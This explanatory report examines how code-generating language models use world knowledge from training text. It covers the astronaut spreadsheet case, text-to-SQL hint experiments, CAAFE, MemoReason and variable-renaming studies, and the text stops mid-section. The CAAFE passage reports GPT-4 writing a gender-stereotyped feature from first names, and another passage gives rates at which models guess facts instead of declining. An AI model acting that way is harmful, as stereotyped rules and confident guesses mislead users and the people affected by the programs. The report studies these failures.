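# Unintended side effects when code-generating language models use world knowledge learned from text

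## How knowledge learned from text enters a generated program

A code-generating model is a language model that turns a request in ordinary language, often with some existing code or data, into a program. Professional programmers use these models in their editors and as agents that write and run whole projects, and people who have never programmed use them through spreadsheets and chat windows. Developers train the models on enormous collections of human writing. From this text the models learn the grammar of Python or Java, but also a great deal that has nothing to do with programming, such as which countries border France, what people usually mean by "recent", and how a form asks for a name.

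A code-generating model brings background knowledge from its training to each request. With this knowledge, it can produce a working program from a request of only a dozen words. The same knowledge can also put something into the program that the user never asked for, or override something the user did ask for. In this report, "side effects" are unwanted consequences for the user, which can occur even when the program runs without any error. Programmers use the term more narrowly, for a function that changes data outside itself.

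### Training and prompting

Training begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text and code. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can use almost anything they can gather. Common Crawl, a project that copies public web pages, produces about 20 terabytes of text a month, according to *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), a review of early experience with AI programming tools. Predicting well takes some knowledge of the world as well as grammar. A model that has to continue "Apollo 11 landed on the" does better if it has picked up something about Apollo 11. The model also picks up habits of speech and prejudices, and no step in pretraining separates these from facts.

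Developers then adapt the model to programming by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a narrower collection. The best-documented early case is Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of the GitHub Copilot programming assistant. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained general GPT language models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on 159 gigabytes of Python files from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. On a test of 164 hand-written problems, GPT-3 solved none, while the largest Codex model solved 28.8 percent with its first program (a measure known as pass@1). Newer models have replaced Codex, and developers have added further training stages, such as reinforcement learning that rewards programs for passing tests, but models still start by predicting what people wrote.

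Chen and colleagues expected Codex to perform better if it was first trained on ordinary text. Doing so made training on code faster but did not improve the final model, and they suggest this may be because the collection of code was so large. Python files also contain a lot of English in comments and names, so knowledge "learned from text" may have come from code rather than prose.

A prompt consists of all the instructions, code, data and documents that the model receives with a request. The user may have typed only a small part of it. Copilot, for example, drew on the open file, related files in the project and file paths. The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats the step until the program is complete. At a temperature setting of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings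 it sometimes picks less likely ones. A token may be likely because of the user's words or because of the model's background knowledge, and the finished program does not show which.

### What a request leaves open

One of the test problems in the Codex paper asks for the sum of all the odd elements in even positions of a list. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer depends on how positions are counted. Python counts from zero, so 5 and 7 are in even positions and the sum is 12. Counting from one puts 8 and 1 in even positions, and the sum is 1 because only 1 is odd. Only the worked examples in the prompt show which count is meant, and the first gives 12 for this list.

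Most requests come without worked examples. Sarkar and colleagues recall computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that an infinite number of valid programs might satisfy a single specification. Many of these differ only in style, but the ones that matter here differ in program semantics, meaning what the program does when it runs. In *In-IDE Code Generation from Natural Language*, Xu, Vasilescu and Neubig (2021) studied 31 programmers using a tool that turned short queries into Python. According to Sarkar and colleagues, the study found that a human expert could not have written the code from 60 percent of the queries. The source file the programmer was working on would often have cleared up the ambiguity. When neither the request nor the rest of the prompt does so, the model can ask for clarification or fill the gap with background knowledge, which is of four kinds.

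The first kind of knowledge is facts. Suppose a user wants to mark all customers in the European Union, and the table has only a column of country names. The program needs a list of member states, and the model will write one, which saves the user a search. But if most of the training text dates from before 2020, the list may also include the United Kingdom.

Other gaps concern the meanings of words and names. In an example from Sarkar and colleagues, an estate agent is more likely to ask for "the largest house" than for the house with the maximum constructed area. In a table of 24 houses in *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023), the house with the largest floor area has four bedrooms and is priced at 1,230,000, while the two houses with the most bedrooms are much cheaper. In another example from that paper, Codex was asked how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans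 had won, and it wrongly counted the rows with New Orleans in the "Host City" column. This gave three, the number of games in the table played there, although the city's team had won one.

Models use technical conventions to fill gaps in requests that users may not know exist. Liu and colleagues found that Codex returned the first element of a list when asked for "the first item" and the second element when asked for "the item in position 1", because list positions in Python start at zero. Conventions can also become outdated. Sarkar and colleagues quote a Copilot user who kept getting code for old versions of a software library that had since changed. But a program written without any such knowledge can be worse. The house table has a column "yr_renovated", which contains 0 for 17 of the 24 houses. A literal translation of a request for houses renovated before 1995 returns 18 houses, because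 0 is less than 1995, but only one of them was renovated before 1995. A model that has learned that programmers use 0 for "never" avoids this mistake without the user having to explain the convention.

Social assumptions are the last kind. A model that writes a school's registration form might include two fields, "mother" and "father", or choose "Mr" or "Ms" based on first names. Such a guess can be a bad thing to build in even if it fits most families at the school, because the program applies it to everyone who fills in the form, and the person who asked for the form may never meet them.

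### The astronaut spreadsheet

Liu and colleagues built a spreadsheet add-in on top of Codex. It puts the user's table and request into one prompt, sends this to the model at temperature zero, runs the Python that comes back and writes the result into the sheet. The user does not see the code. In their example, which is small enough to check by hand, a fictional journalist has a table of NASA astronauts that gives each person's total hours in space and lists their missions in a single cell, separated by commas. She types "calculate average mission length".

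The program has to divide hours by missions, but no column contains the number of missions. Codex supplied a rule that counts how often the letters "STS" occur in the missions cell. Joseph Acaba spent 3,307 hours in space, and his missions cell contains "STS-119 (Discovery), ISS-31/32 (Soyuz)". "STS" occurs there once, so the program divides by one and returns 3,307. He flew two missions, so the right answer is 1,653.5. Where a cell has no "STS", the program divides by zero and the result is empty.

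A similar table, which Liu and colleagues print in full because they used it in a user study, lists 23 astronauts. Some rows show what the rule does to it:

| Astronaut | Missions cell | Hours | Result of the "STS" rule | Correct average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Adamson | STS-28 (Columbia), STS-43 (Atlantis) | 334 | 167 | 167 |
| Joseph Acaba | STS-119 (Discovery), ISS-31/32 (Soyuz) | 3,307 | 3,307 | 1,653.5 |
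| Michael Barratt | ISS-19/20 (Soyuz), STS-133 (Discovery) | 5,075 | 5,075 | 2,537.5 |
| Joseph Allen | ST-5 (Columbia), STS 51-A (Discovery) | 313 | 313 | 156.5 |
| Neil Armstrong | Gemini 8, Apollo 11 | 205 | empty | 102.5 |

The rule gives the correct number for 17 astronauts in the table. It leaves the cells for Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin and William Anders empty because they flew before the Space Shuttle existed. For Acaba, Barratt and Allen, it gives plausible but wrong numbers (Allen's is wrong because "STS-5" is misprinted as "ST-5"). The empty cells make the journalist in the example suspicious. She finds the cause because the add-in also displays a grounded utterance, a plain-language restatement of the generated code that she can edit and submit as her next request. She replaces the rule with the number of commas plus one. If every astronaut in her table had flown on the Shuttle at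 least once, there would have been no empty cells to alert her.

The rule may have come from training text, from the prompt, or from both. STS stands for Space Transportation System, NASA's official name for the Shuttle program, and writing about astronauts is full of these codes, so a model could have learned from it that "STS" marks a mission. But the prompt also included the table, and in the printed version 46 of the 54 missions carry the letters. A model trained on no text about the Shuttle could therefore have chosen "STS" as the most regular string in the column. This case alone is not enough to determine the source. An experimenter would have to change one influence and hold the other fixed, for instance by showing the model the column headings without the cells, or by replacing "STS" throughout with a meaningless code and checking whether the program counts that instead.

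### Why programs have strong defaults

Programmers can in principle write almost anything, but Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2012), in *On the Naturalness of Software*, suspected that in practice people write much the same things over and over. They tested this with a simple language model that predicts each token from the few tokens before it. They measured cross-entropy, the average number of bits of surprise per token. A token has 2 bits of surprise if the model gave it a probability of one in four, and 8 bits if the probability was one in 256. On English texts, the average came down to just under 8 bits. On ten Java projects with the comments removed, it was far lower, in some cases under 2 bits.

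Java's stricter grammar appears to be only part of the reason it is more predictable than English. Hindle and colleagues trained models on individual projects and found that each project was more predictable from its own code than from any other project's, although all ten were written in Java. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) found Java still more repetitive than English after allowing for grammar in several ways, and *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* (2019) reports that code is 8 to 16 times more predictable than English.

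*A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (Allamanis, Barr and colleagues, 2017) describes the naturalness hypothesis, which holds that software is a form of human communication, so large bodies of code have statistical patterns like those of ordinary language, and tools can exploit them. In this view, the computer needs only the program's semantics, but human readers also rely on identifiers, the names programmers choose for variables, functions and other parts of a program. Identifiers make up almost 70 percent of the characters in code but have no effect on what the program does. If a function called "average" returns the median, the computer runs it without reporting an error. A model trained to predict source code learns from both the semantics and the names, and the names bring in the meanings of ordinary words.

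Code-generating models are useful because code is repetitive, which lets a short prompt produce a long and mostly correct program. The same repetition makes a model strongly favor common patterns. Hindle and colleagues found that every project has its own habits, so patterns learned from public code will sometimes be wrong for a particular user's project.

### Prior and fit

A little probability makes this more precise. A prior is how likely a model finds an interpretation or a program before it takes account of the particular request. The fit measures how well the request suits that program: how probable these words would be from someone who wanted it. The weight of a program is then

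weight = prior × fit

and the model's chance of writing it is its share of the total weight.

Suppose an employee at a company whose financial year starts in April asks for sales "by our quarters". "Quarter" usually means a calendar quarter, so assume, with numbers made up for illustration, that the prior favors that reading by 9 to 1. The word "our" is evidence for the other reading, because a person who means the company's own quarters is, say, 4.5 times as likely to use it. Calendar quarters still lead by 9 to 4.5, or 2 to 1. If the software's choice follows these weights, the employee gets calendar quarters every time at temperature zero. If it draws programs in proportion to their weight, she gets them two times in three. Her request did indicate which quarters she meant, but not strongly enough to outweigh the prior. If she had written that the year starts on April 1, the wording might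 have favored her reading by 100 to 1, and the program would very probably have been right.

This account describes how the network behaves, and the network need not store a prior and a fit or multiply them internally. It turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token, which elementary probability theory lets us rewrite as a prior times a fit. Some prior and fit will therefore always match the output for a single prompt, so one prompt cannot test the account. A test requires measuring the prior separately, for example with a neutrally worded request, and then checking whether the same prior still explains the output when the wording changes.

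Background knowledge helps when the user means the usual thing, and the stronger the prior, the less the user has to write. The same knowledge does harm when the user means something else. Nothing visible in the program shows which has happened, since the model produces both outcomes in the same way and both programs run.

World knowledge can help a model meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) describes a test with 60 plausible requirements across three tasks, in which researchers left some requirements out of the prompt and checked whether the output met them anyway. It often did, but the models guessed inconsistently, and after a model update their handling of unstated requirements was more likely to get worse than their handling of stated ones. We would expect this from the account, since an update can change the prior while the prompt stays the same.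 Stating every requirement in a single prompt did not solve the problem, because performance fell.

If several programs generated from the same request disagree, the request was probably vague, but agreement does not show that it was clear. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested this on deliberately underspecified versions of standard programming problems. On average, the programs disagreed 2.79 times as much as they did on the original problems. But on the underspecified versions of MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises, the researchers could not tell the ten programs generated for a task apart by their behavior in 50.3 to 73.0 percent of tasks, depending on the model and the version. If a model chose one reading of a request 90 percent of the time, all ten programs would follow that reading only about 35 percent of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so on many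 of these tasks the model probably favored one reading even more strongly. MBPP has been public for years, and models may have seen some of its exercises in training, which would also narrow their answers.

A related idea is shortcut learning, the tendency of trained models to rely on shortcuts, which are cues that usually predict the right answer in the training data but do not determine it. Counting "STS" resembles a shortcut because it works for 17 of the 23 astronauts only because most missions in the table are Shuttle missions. The prior is about which program is most probable under the model, and a shortcut is about which input feature the model uses, but both give good results on ordinary cases and bad results on unusual ones.

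*Reframing Instructional Prompts to GPTk's Language* (Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from ordinary language. When told to generate an incorrect answer to a question asking for the capital of the US, GPT-3 answered "Washington, DC". Questions in its training text usually come with correct answers, and the word "incorrect" did not outweigh that pattern.

### Where the claim comes from

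Liu and colleagues grant that code-generating models can use knowledge about the world learned from ordinary text, but add that "it is unreliable and can lead to unanticipated side effects". They cite the study by Mishra and colleagues to support this claim and report no result of their own. They use the claim to justify a switch in the second interface in their study, with which users confirm that their query needs no outside knowledge to interpret.

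That study compares original and reworded instructions on 12 language tasks, such as writing questions about a passage, classifying text and producing wrong answers on purpose. None of the tasks involves programming. The study tests several versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and, for comparison, a smaller trained model called BART. It scores each output by how much it overlaps with a reference answer. Rewording raised the average score of the instruction-following version of GPT-3 from 44 to 58 percent with five examples in the prompt, and from 33 to 50 percent without examples.

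Liu and colleagues evidently had in mind one of the five principles behind the rewording, which is to replace terms that require background knowledge with concrete patterns. In the main example, the original instruction asks for long, interesting questions that require "commonsense", and the reworded one tells the model to use phrases like "what may happen" and "why might". GPT-3 did better with the reworded instruction, but those phrases also give it the opening words of a good answer, so the gain does not show that the need for background knowledge had been the obstacle.

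The "STS" rule also differs from most of the failures that Mishra and colleagues describe, in which GPT-3 understands too little and either ignores an abstract term in the instruction or copies it into the output. With the "STS" rule, the model adds something that nobody requested. The study does mention a similar problem in reading tasks, where GPT-3 sometimes answered from its background knowledge instead of the passage it was given. Mishra and colleagues don't count these cases separately. They group them with other failures in which GPT-3 did the conventional task instead of the requested one, and this group makes up 12 percent of the errors that rewording corrected in their sample. This is evidence that a model's knowledge can override the material in a prompt, but it comes from a 2021 model that was writing English rather than code.

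## Experiments that supply or hide background information

An experimenter can find out what background knowledge contributes to a program by keeping the request fixed and changing what else is in the prompt. A task well suited to this method is text-to-SQL, in which a model translates a question in ordinary language into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. The experimenter can add or remove a written hint about the data, run the queries and compare their results with the right answer.

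*Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?* (Li, Hui and colleagues, 2023) introduced BIRD, a collection of 12,751 questions about 95 databases on subjects from health care to sports. Two annotators working separately had to agree on each question's reference query, and most questions have a hint that experts checked.

### One question with and without its hint

A simplified version of one BIRD question is "Which patients had two or more laboratory examinations with a hematocrit above the normal range?" Hematocrit is the percentage of blood volume that red cells take up. The full question calls for each patient's ID and age, but we leave out the age here because it comes from another table.

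The schema, or list of tables and columns, has one table called Laboratory. Its column ID identifies the patient, its column HCT contains the hematocrit, and each row is one examination. These five rows are made up:

| ID | HCT |
|---|---|
| 101 | 50.8 |
| 101 | 53.1 |
| 102 | 52.0 |
| 102 | 54.2 |
| 103 | 47.5 |

The schema does not define the normal range, so a model without the hint has to recall one. Medical references often put the upper limit for men at about 50 percent, so the model might write this:

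```sql
SELECT ID FROM Laboratory
WHERE HCT > 50
GROUP BY ID
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 2;
```

The query keeps the examinations above 50, groups them by patient and returns the patients with at least two. Here it returns patients 101 and 102.

Yun and Lee (2025), in *SEED*, quote BIRD's hint for this question, which defines a value above the normal range as 52 or more. A model that follows the hint writes:

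```sql
SELECT ID FROM Laboratory
WHERE HCT >= 52
GROUP BY ID
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 2;
```

Patient 101 now has only one qualifying examination, and the query returns 102 alone.

A limit of 50 is medically sensible, but the files that describe this database give the normal HCT range as 29 to 52. Both queries run, and a user who sees only the patient numbers cannot tell which limit the model chose. The reference query that Li and colleagues print for this question uses "HCT > 52", without the equals sign. It would return nothing for the five rows, because no patient in them has two examinations above 52.

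### How much the hints help

BIRD's main score, execution accuracy, is the share of questions for which the generated query returns the same result as the reference query. In Li and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 scored 34.88 percent without hints and 54.89 percent with them. The data engineers and database students who worked on the benchmark scored 72.37 percent without hints and 92.96 percent with them. Both gained about 20 percentage points, so the hints evidently contain a lot that skilled people do not know either.

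This limits what we can learn about background knowledge from the comparison. A gain from hints shows that the model lacked some information or failed to use it. The score without hints already includes the effects of the model's background knowledge and of what it could get from the question and the schema, without separating the two.

Many hints have little to do with knowledge of the world. Some are formulas, and some connect a word in the question to the database's own term, such as "women" to "female". The most common kind, which 70.1 percent of the questions need, explains the values in a column. For a question about accounts with "weekly issuance", for instance, the hint gives the matching value in the "frequency" column, "POPLATEK TYDNE". This is Czech for a weekly fee, so a model that has learned some Czech could answer the question without the hint.

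Yun and Lee argue that most of this information is not external because, apart from the formulas, a careful reader could find it all in the schema, the description files and the stored values. They had language models write hints from these materials. These hints raised the score of CodeS-15B, a smaller model trained for SQL, from 44.39 to 57.69 percent on BIRD's public development questions, higher than the 55.35 percent it scored with the human hints. A stronger system, RSL-SQL with GPT-4o, rose only from 54.50 to 58.28 percent, about a third of its gain with the human hints, which took it to 65.78 percent.

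*DIVER* (Nan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that the human hints often repeat parts of the reference query. No real user would provide this help. For example, one question asks for the highest rate of free school meals in Alameda County, and its hint gives the division of two columns exactly as it appears in the answer. After training with hints, CodeS-7B scored 57.17 percent with them but 41.72 percent in a test without this overlap. A version trained without hints scored 44.98 percent in the same test, so training with hints had made the model somewhat dependent on them.

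A model can also make errors by following incorrect hints. Yun and Lee found mistakes in 105 of the 1,534 hints for the development questions, such as a wrong column or the wrong capitalization of a value. Correcting these hints raised CodeS-15B's score on the 105 questions from 44.76 to 54.29 percent.

A better method can make up for missing hints even when the model stays the same. *Before Generation, Align it!*, a 2024 study of text-to-SQL errors, reports that GPT-4 scored 54.38 percent on the test set without hints when it used a more elaborate procedure. Li and colleagues had measured almost the same score with hints and a plain prompt. At least part of the original gap therefore came from how the system used the information it already had, including the database.

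The gap remains in newer models. *AptMQL-Bench* (Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic, 2026) adapted 3,186 BIRD questions to MongoDB, a database with its own query language, and tested eight models. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 57.38 percent without hints and 70.34 percent with them. Anthropic has released stronger models since.

| System | Questions | Without hints | With hints | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
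| GPT-4, plain prompt | BIRD, test | 34.88 | 54.89 | 20.01 |
| Engineers and students | BIRD, test | 72.37 | 92.96 | 20.59 |
| RSL-SQL with GPT-4o | BIRD, development | 54.50 | 65.78 | 11.28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | AptMQL-Bench | 57.38 | 70.34 | 12.96 |

The rows use different questions and scoring rules, so only the gain within a row is a fair comparison. Claude Opus 4.5's score without hints may also overstate its ability. Nguyen and colleagues took their questions word for word from the public parts of BIRD, which had been online for about three years. The model could have seen the questions, hints and SQL answers in training, although the MongoDB queries were new. Li and colleagues tried to rule this out in their own test by building 15 new databases and keeping the test questions hidden.

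Most published BIRD scores measure performance when the user supplies expert notes, or hints, with every question. Nan and colleagues counted 52 methods on the public ranking, and only five reported a result without hints. Developers now design systems to use the hints. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) prompts the model to restate each hint as a requirement before writing the query, then check the finished query against it.

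### Everyday phrases and private definitions

BIRD tests whether a model can do without a hint. Another approach is to reword a question so that answering it takes a little more knowledge. Gan, Chen and Purver (2021) did this in *Exploring Underexplored Limitations of Cross-Domain Text-to-SQL Generalization*. They selected 535 questions from Spider, an older text-to-SQL benchmark, and changed 265 of them to create Spider-DK, for "domain knowledge". For example, they changed "in the order of birth date" to "order of their birth date from old to young".

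The best model on Spider-DK scored 67.8 percent on the original 535 questions, 44.1 percent on the new set, and 27.1 percent on the changed questions alone. These models date from 2021 and are far weaker than current ones, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. The errors are still instructive because Gan and colleagues could compare them with the training examples.

When asked to sort people by birth date "from oldest to youngest", the model wrote a query that put the latest dates first, so someone born in 2001 would appear above someone born in 1950. Gan and colleagues suggest this happened because "from old to young" appears more often in the training questions with a column of ages, where the highest number does belong at the top. The model probably learned this shortcut from the text-to-SQL training data, which pairs questions with code, rather than from general prose.

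Gan and colleagues also discuss the question "how many major cities are there?" from GeoQuery, a benchmark about US geography. General knowledge cannot settle it, because GeoQuery defines a major city as one with more than 150,000 people. When the researchers asked five computer science graduate students to write the query, none got it right. A model that uses the 150,000 threshold without a hint has probably learned it from GeoQuery, so a right answer does not show that the model understands the world better than the students. Companies have many private definitions of this kind, which they can write down for their data tools.

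### Facts that the database does not contain

Some questions depend on public facts that the database doesn't contain. To build a test called TAG-Bench, Biswal, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Text2SQL is Not Enough*, changed 80 questions from five BIRD databases so that half needed an outside fact and the other half needed a judgment about text, such as which comments on a post are the most sarcastic. They changed a question about California schools to ask about schools in Silicon Valley, but the database lists each school's city and has no column for the region. They limited another question, about soccer players, to those taller than the basketball player Stephen Curry.

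Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, had to put the missing facts into its SQL, and it answered 20 percent of the knowledge questions correctly. Biswal and colleagues then wrote a program for each question by hand. For the Silicon Valley question, their program collected the distinct city names, used the same model to classify each city as inside or outside the region, and filtered and sorted the data with ordinary code. These programs, which explicitly call the model for facts, answered 53 percent of the knowledge questions correctly.

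The model evidently had more of the necessary knowledge than its SQL used. Judging one city at a time may be easier than producing a complete list in the middle of a query. However, the comparison does not test that idea cleanly, because people who knew the schema wrote the better programs, and their skill accounts for part of the 33-point difference.

One of the hand-written programs contains an unstated choice about what "highest longitude" means. The full question asks for the grades taught at the school "with the highest longitude" in Silicon Valley. California's longitudes are negative, around −122, so the highest is the farthest east, but the program ignores the minus sign and picks the school farthest west. If the official answer does the same, a model could list every Silicon Valley city correctly and still fail the question.

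Biswal and colleagues took up this problem partly because of questions from users at the data company Databricks. One user asked for the "QoQ trends" for the "retail" vertical, from a table of account names, products and revenue. A model may usefully recall from its training text that QoQ stands for "quarter over quarter" and that a certain customer is a supermarket chain. But it can only guess whether this company compares each quarter with the one before or with the same quarter a year earlier, because it cannot learn that from public text.

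TAG-Bench dates from 2024 and tested a model from that year. Newer models have more world knowledge and write better SQL, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Its questions are still good examples of requests that no system could answer from the database alone.

### Disguised column names

Hiding information gives more direct evidence that background knowledge helps than supplying it does. If a model does worse when an experimenter replaces meaningful column names with empty ones, the names were helping it, and a name such as "temperature" can help only a model that has learned what temperature is. *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (Hollmann, Müller and Hutter, 2023) reports this comparison for a system called CAAFE.

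CAAFE does feature engineering, computing new columns that make a table easier to learn from. To help predict which children with a sore throat have a bacterial infection, for example, a doctor might suggest a column that marks patients with both a fever and a runny nose. CAAFE gives GPT-4 a description of the dataset, the column names, ten sample rows and some statistics, and GPT-4 writes Python code for a new column. CAAFE then trains a classifier (a program that predicts a category) with and without the column, and keeps the column only if predictions on held-out data improve. It repeats the whole process ten times.

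Hollmann and colleagues measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. For a prediction with two outcomes, this is the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 14 datasets, the average rose from 0.798 without new columns to 0.822 with columns generated by GPT-4. When the researchers withheld the column names and the dataset description, the average with GPT-4 was only 0.800, so nearly all of the gain disappeared. The older GPT-3.5 scored 0.806 with the names and 0.807 without them, so it apparently could not use them.

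A single dataset of tic-tac-toe positions accounts for about 77 percent of the total improvement across the 14 datasets. The task is to predict whether "x" has won, and the score rose from 0.699 to 0.954. On the other 13 datasets, the average gain was only about 0.006. The tic-tac-toe columns have names like "top-left-square", and GPT-4 has learned the rules of the game from text, so it could write code that checks the sets of three squares that form a line. With the names hidden, the table is nine columns of zeros, ones and twos, and nothing shows which columns form a line.

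The second-largest gain, from 0.844 to 0.882, came on a dataset about a balance scale. Its description states the rule, which is to multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results, so GPT-4 could take the formula from the prompt. Hollmann and colleagues hid the names and the description together, so their comparison does not separate what GPT-4 recalled from what the description supplied. Hiding one at a time would give a cleaner test of each.

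GPT-4 may also have memorized information about the datasets themselves. Ten of the 14 come from OpenML, a public collection, and were available before September 2021, when GPT-4's training data mostly ends, so its training text could have included descriptions of them and other people's code for analyzing them. Hollmann and colleagues therefore added four datasets released after that date on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. GPT-4 improved the score on all four, but by only 0.0003 to 0.0102, which is less than the variation between random splits of the same data.

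A new dataset can still resemble older ones. One of the four new datasets, "Spaceship Titanic", is a variation on the real ship's passenger list, which beginners' data science courses often use. GPT-4 sorted the spaceship's passengers into age groups, a standard step in exercises with the original list. It could have learned this step from medical writing, travel statistics or thousands of Titanic notebooks, and CAAFE's results are consistent with all three.

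Disguised names also occur outside experiments. *Optimized Feature Generation for Tabular Data via LLMs with Decision Tree Reasoning* (2024) notes that organizations in finance and medicine often obscure column names and values to protect confidentiality. CAAFE then has little information to use. A name with no meaning does not point the model toward the wrong program, as a misleading one might.

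CAAFE's check on held-out data removes many bad ideas, but it cannot remove a prejudice that is also in the data. To show this, Hollmann and colleagues made up a dataset for predicting whether a person is a doctor or a nurse from their first name. In the sample that GPT-4 saw, Jack, Frank and Travis were doctors, while Anna, Laura and Sophia were not. GPT-4 wrote a column that records whether the name ends in "a", and explained in a comment that such names may be more common among women. Because the sample matched the stereotype, either could have led GPT-4 to write the column. In biased data, such a column would improve the predictions, so CAAFE would keep it.

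### Real and invented names

A newer experiment disguises the facts while leaving the meaning of ordinary words alone. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, started from 100 Wikipedia excerpts on well-known subjects such as the Apollo program, with 12 questions for each. They then replaced the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, while keeping dates in order and making sure that totals still added up. A question about the invented version takes the same steps of reasoning as the original, and the prompt contains all the information that an answer needs. (For some questions, the right response is that the text does not give the answer.)

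All nine models in the study did worse with the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed along with the facts, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. Across all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model overall, went from 95.67 percent with real facts to 92.30 percent with invented ones. Its error rate therefore rose from 4.33 to 7.70 percent, a factor of about 1.8.

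The models rarely answered from memory, as GPT-3 had when it was asked for an incorrect answer and gave the real capital of the US. When they failed on reasoning questions about the invented versions, they gave the real-world answer in only 1.0 to 3.2 percent of cases. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to reason about, but Tighidet and colleagues could not identify how. Giving one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, more room for reasoning did not remove the difference.

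Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the facts. Accuracy fell as the share of invented facts rose toward half, then partly recovered as the share approached 100 percent. A text that mixes familiar names with changed facts thus appears harder than one in which everything is new. Business data often contain this mix, since a company may use ordinary words like "quarter" and "region" in its own way.

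MemoReason tests answers in words, and programming tasks might give a different result. A program often refers to a column without the model having to reason about each name in it, so invented names should cause less trouble. But when the model has to interpret sample rows or a document before writing code, the task is more like MemoReason's, and some of the same difficulty is likely.

### When the recalled fact is wrong

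The experiments show that models use background knowledge, often with better results, but a model also has to detect when it lacks a fact. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. The "hallucination rate" considers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it guessed instead of declining. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), also from Artificial Analysis, reports 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

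A model with a high rate can still be wrong only rarely overall if it knows nearly everything, because it then has few occasions to guess. Suppose a program needs to sort 40 towns by region, and the model knows the right region for 38 of them. At a rate of 59 percent, it would get about one of the other two wrong on average. At 4 percent, it would nearly always say that it did not know. These rates may not carry over to programming, because AA-Omniscience does not test code. Models may guess more when writing programs, because a plain list of towns in a query either includes a town or leaves it out, with no entry for "not sure".

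Users can see a wrong fact in a chat answer and check it. If someone asks how tall Stephen Curry is and the model replies "191 centimeters", the user can look it up and will find that sources give both 188 and 191. When the model writes a database query to count soccer players taller than Curry, the same number becomes a filter. The user sees only the final count, which includes players between the two heights only if the query uses 188.

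The size of the error depends on what the program does next. If a list of Silicon Valley cities leaves out Milpitas, a count of schools will be a little too low. But if the program picks the school with the best test scores, and that school is in Milpitas, it will return the wrong school. Nothing in the result will show that Milpitas is missing. If the user saves the program and runs it next year on new data, it will leave out Milpitas again.

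## Experiments that rename variables and functions

When Hollmann and colleagues hid the column names in their datasets, they removed information that GPT-4 needed. By contrast, an experimenter can rename the variables and functions in a finished program without changing its behavior, as long as each name still refers to the same thing throughout.

### One function under three sets of names

This made-up function computes an average:

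```python
def average_price(prices):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
        total = total + price
    return total / len(prices)
```

A behavior-preserving renaming changes identifiers consistently, so that the program still does the same thing. Here is the function with neutral names:

```python
def func0(var0):
    var1 = 0
    for var2 in var0:
        var1 = var1 + var2
    return var1 / len(var0)
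```

And here it is with misleading names:

```python
def highest_score(scores):
    best = 0
    for score in scores:
        best = best + score
    return best / len(scores)
```

For the list 2, 4, 9, all three versions return 5. Someone who looked only at the names in the last version would expect 9. (The built-in function "len" keeps its name, because swapping built-in functions does change what a program does.)

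Renaming isolates the effect of names because the three versions perform the same operations in the same order. If a model describes only the last one as finding a maximum, the names must be the cause. A lower score with neutral names is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost useful information or may have seen little code full of names like "var1".

Renaming also cannot show whether a model learned to connect "highest" with a maximum from English prose or from the names in code.

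An early study, *How Does Naming Affect LLMs on Code Analysis Tasks?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), shows how much information names carry. It tested GraphCodeBERT, a small model for analyzing code, on programs whose names had been replaced with random strings or with names shuffled from other code, which might turn "bubble_sort" into "aes_encryption". In one task, the model had to find the function that fits a description among 999 others. It scored 1 if it ranked the right function first, one half if second, and so on. For Java, the average fell from 70.36 percent to about 17 percent when all the names were replaced. In another task, the model had to decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, and its score fell only from 94.87 percent to about 85. This task involves no English description, so the model depends less on words.

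Shuffled names reduced performance in the search task only slightly more than random strings did (17.03 against 17.42 percent for Java). This may be because Wang and colleagues retrained the model on each set of renamed code, which let it learn that the names were uninformative. They also asked ChatGPT to review a solution to a well-known puzzle about dropping eggs from a building. ChatGPT explained the original code correctly, but when the names were random strings, it replied that they gave no indication of the function's purpose. The researchers had also inserted useless code into that version, so the names may not have been the only obstacle.

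### Names that steer the answer

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a larger test called Face/Off, in which most of the models had learned only from code with ordinary names. Each program appears under four naming conditions:

- The original names.
- Similar names, which the researchers picked with the help of a small code model.
- Neutral placeholders such as "func0" and "var0".
- Misleading names from an unrelated function, the donor. The donor's function name replaces the function name, its first variable replaces the first variable, and so on.

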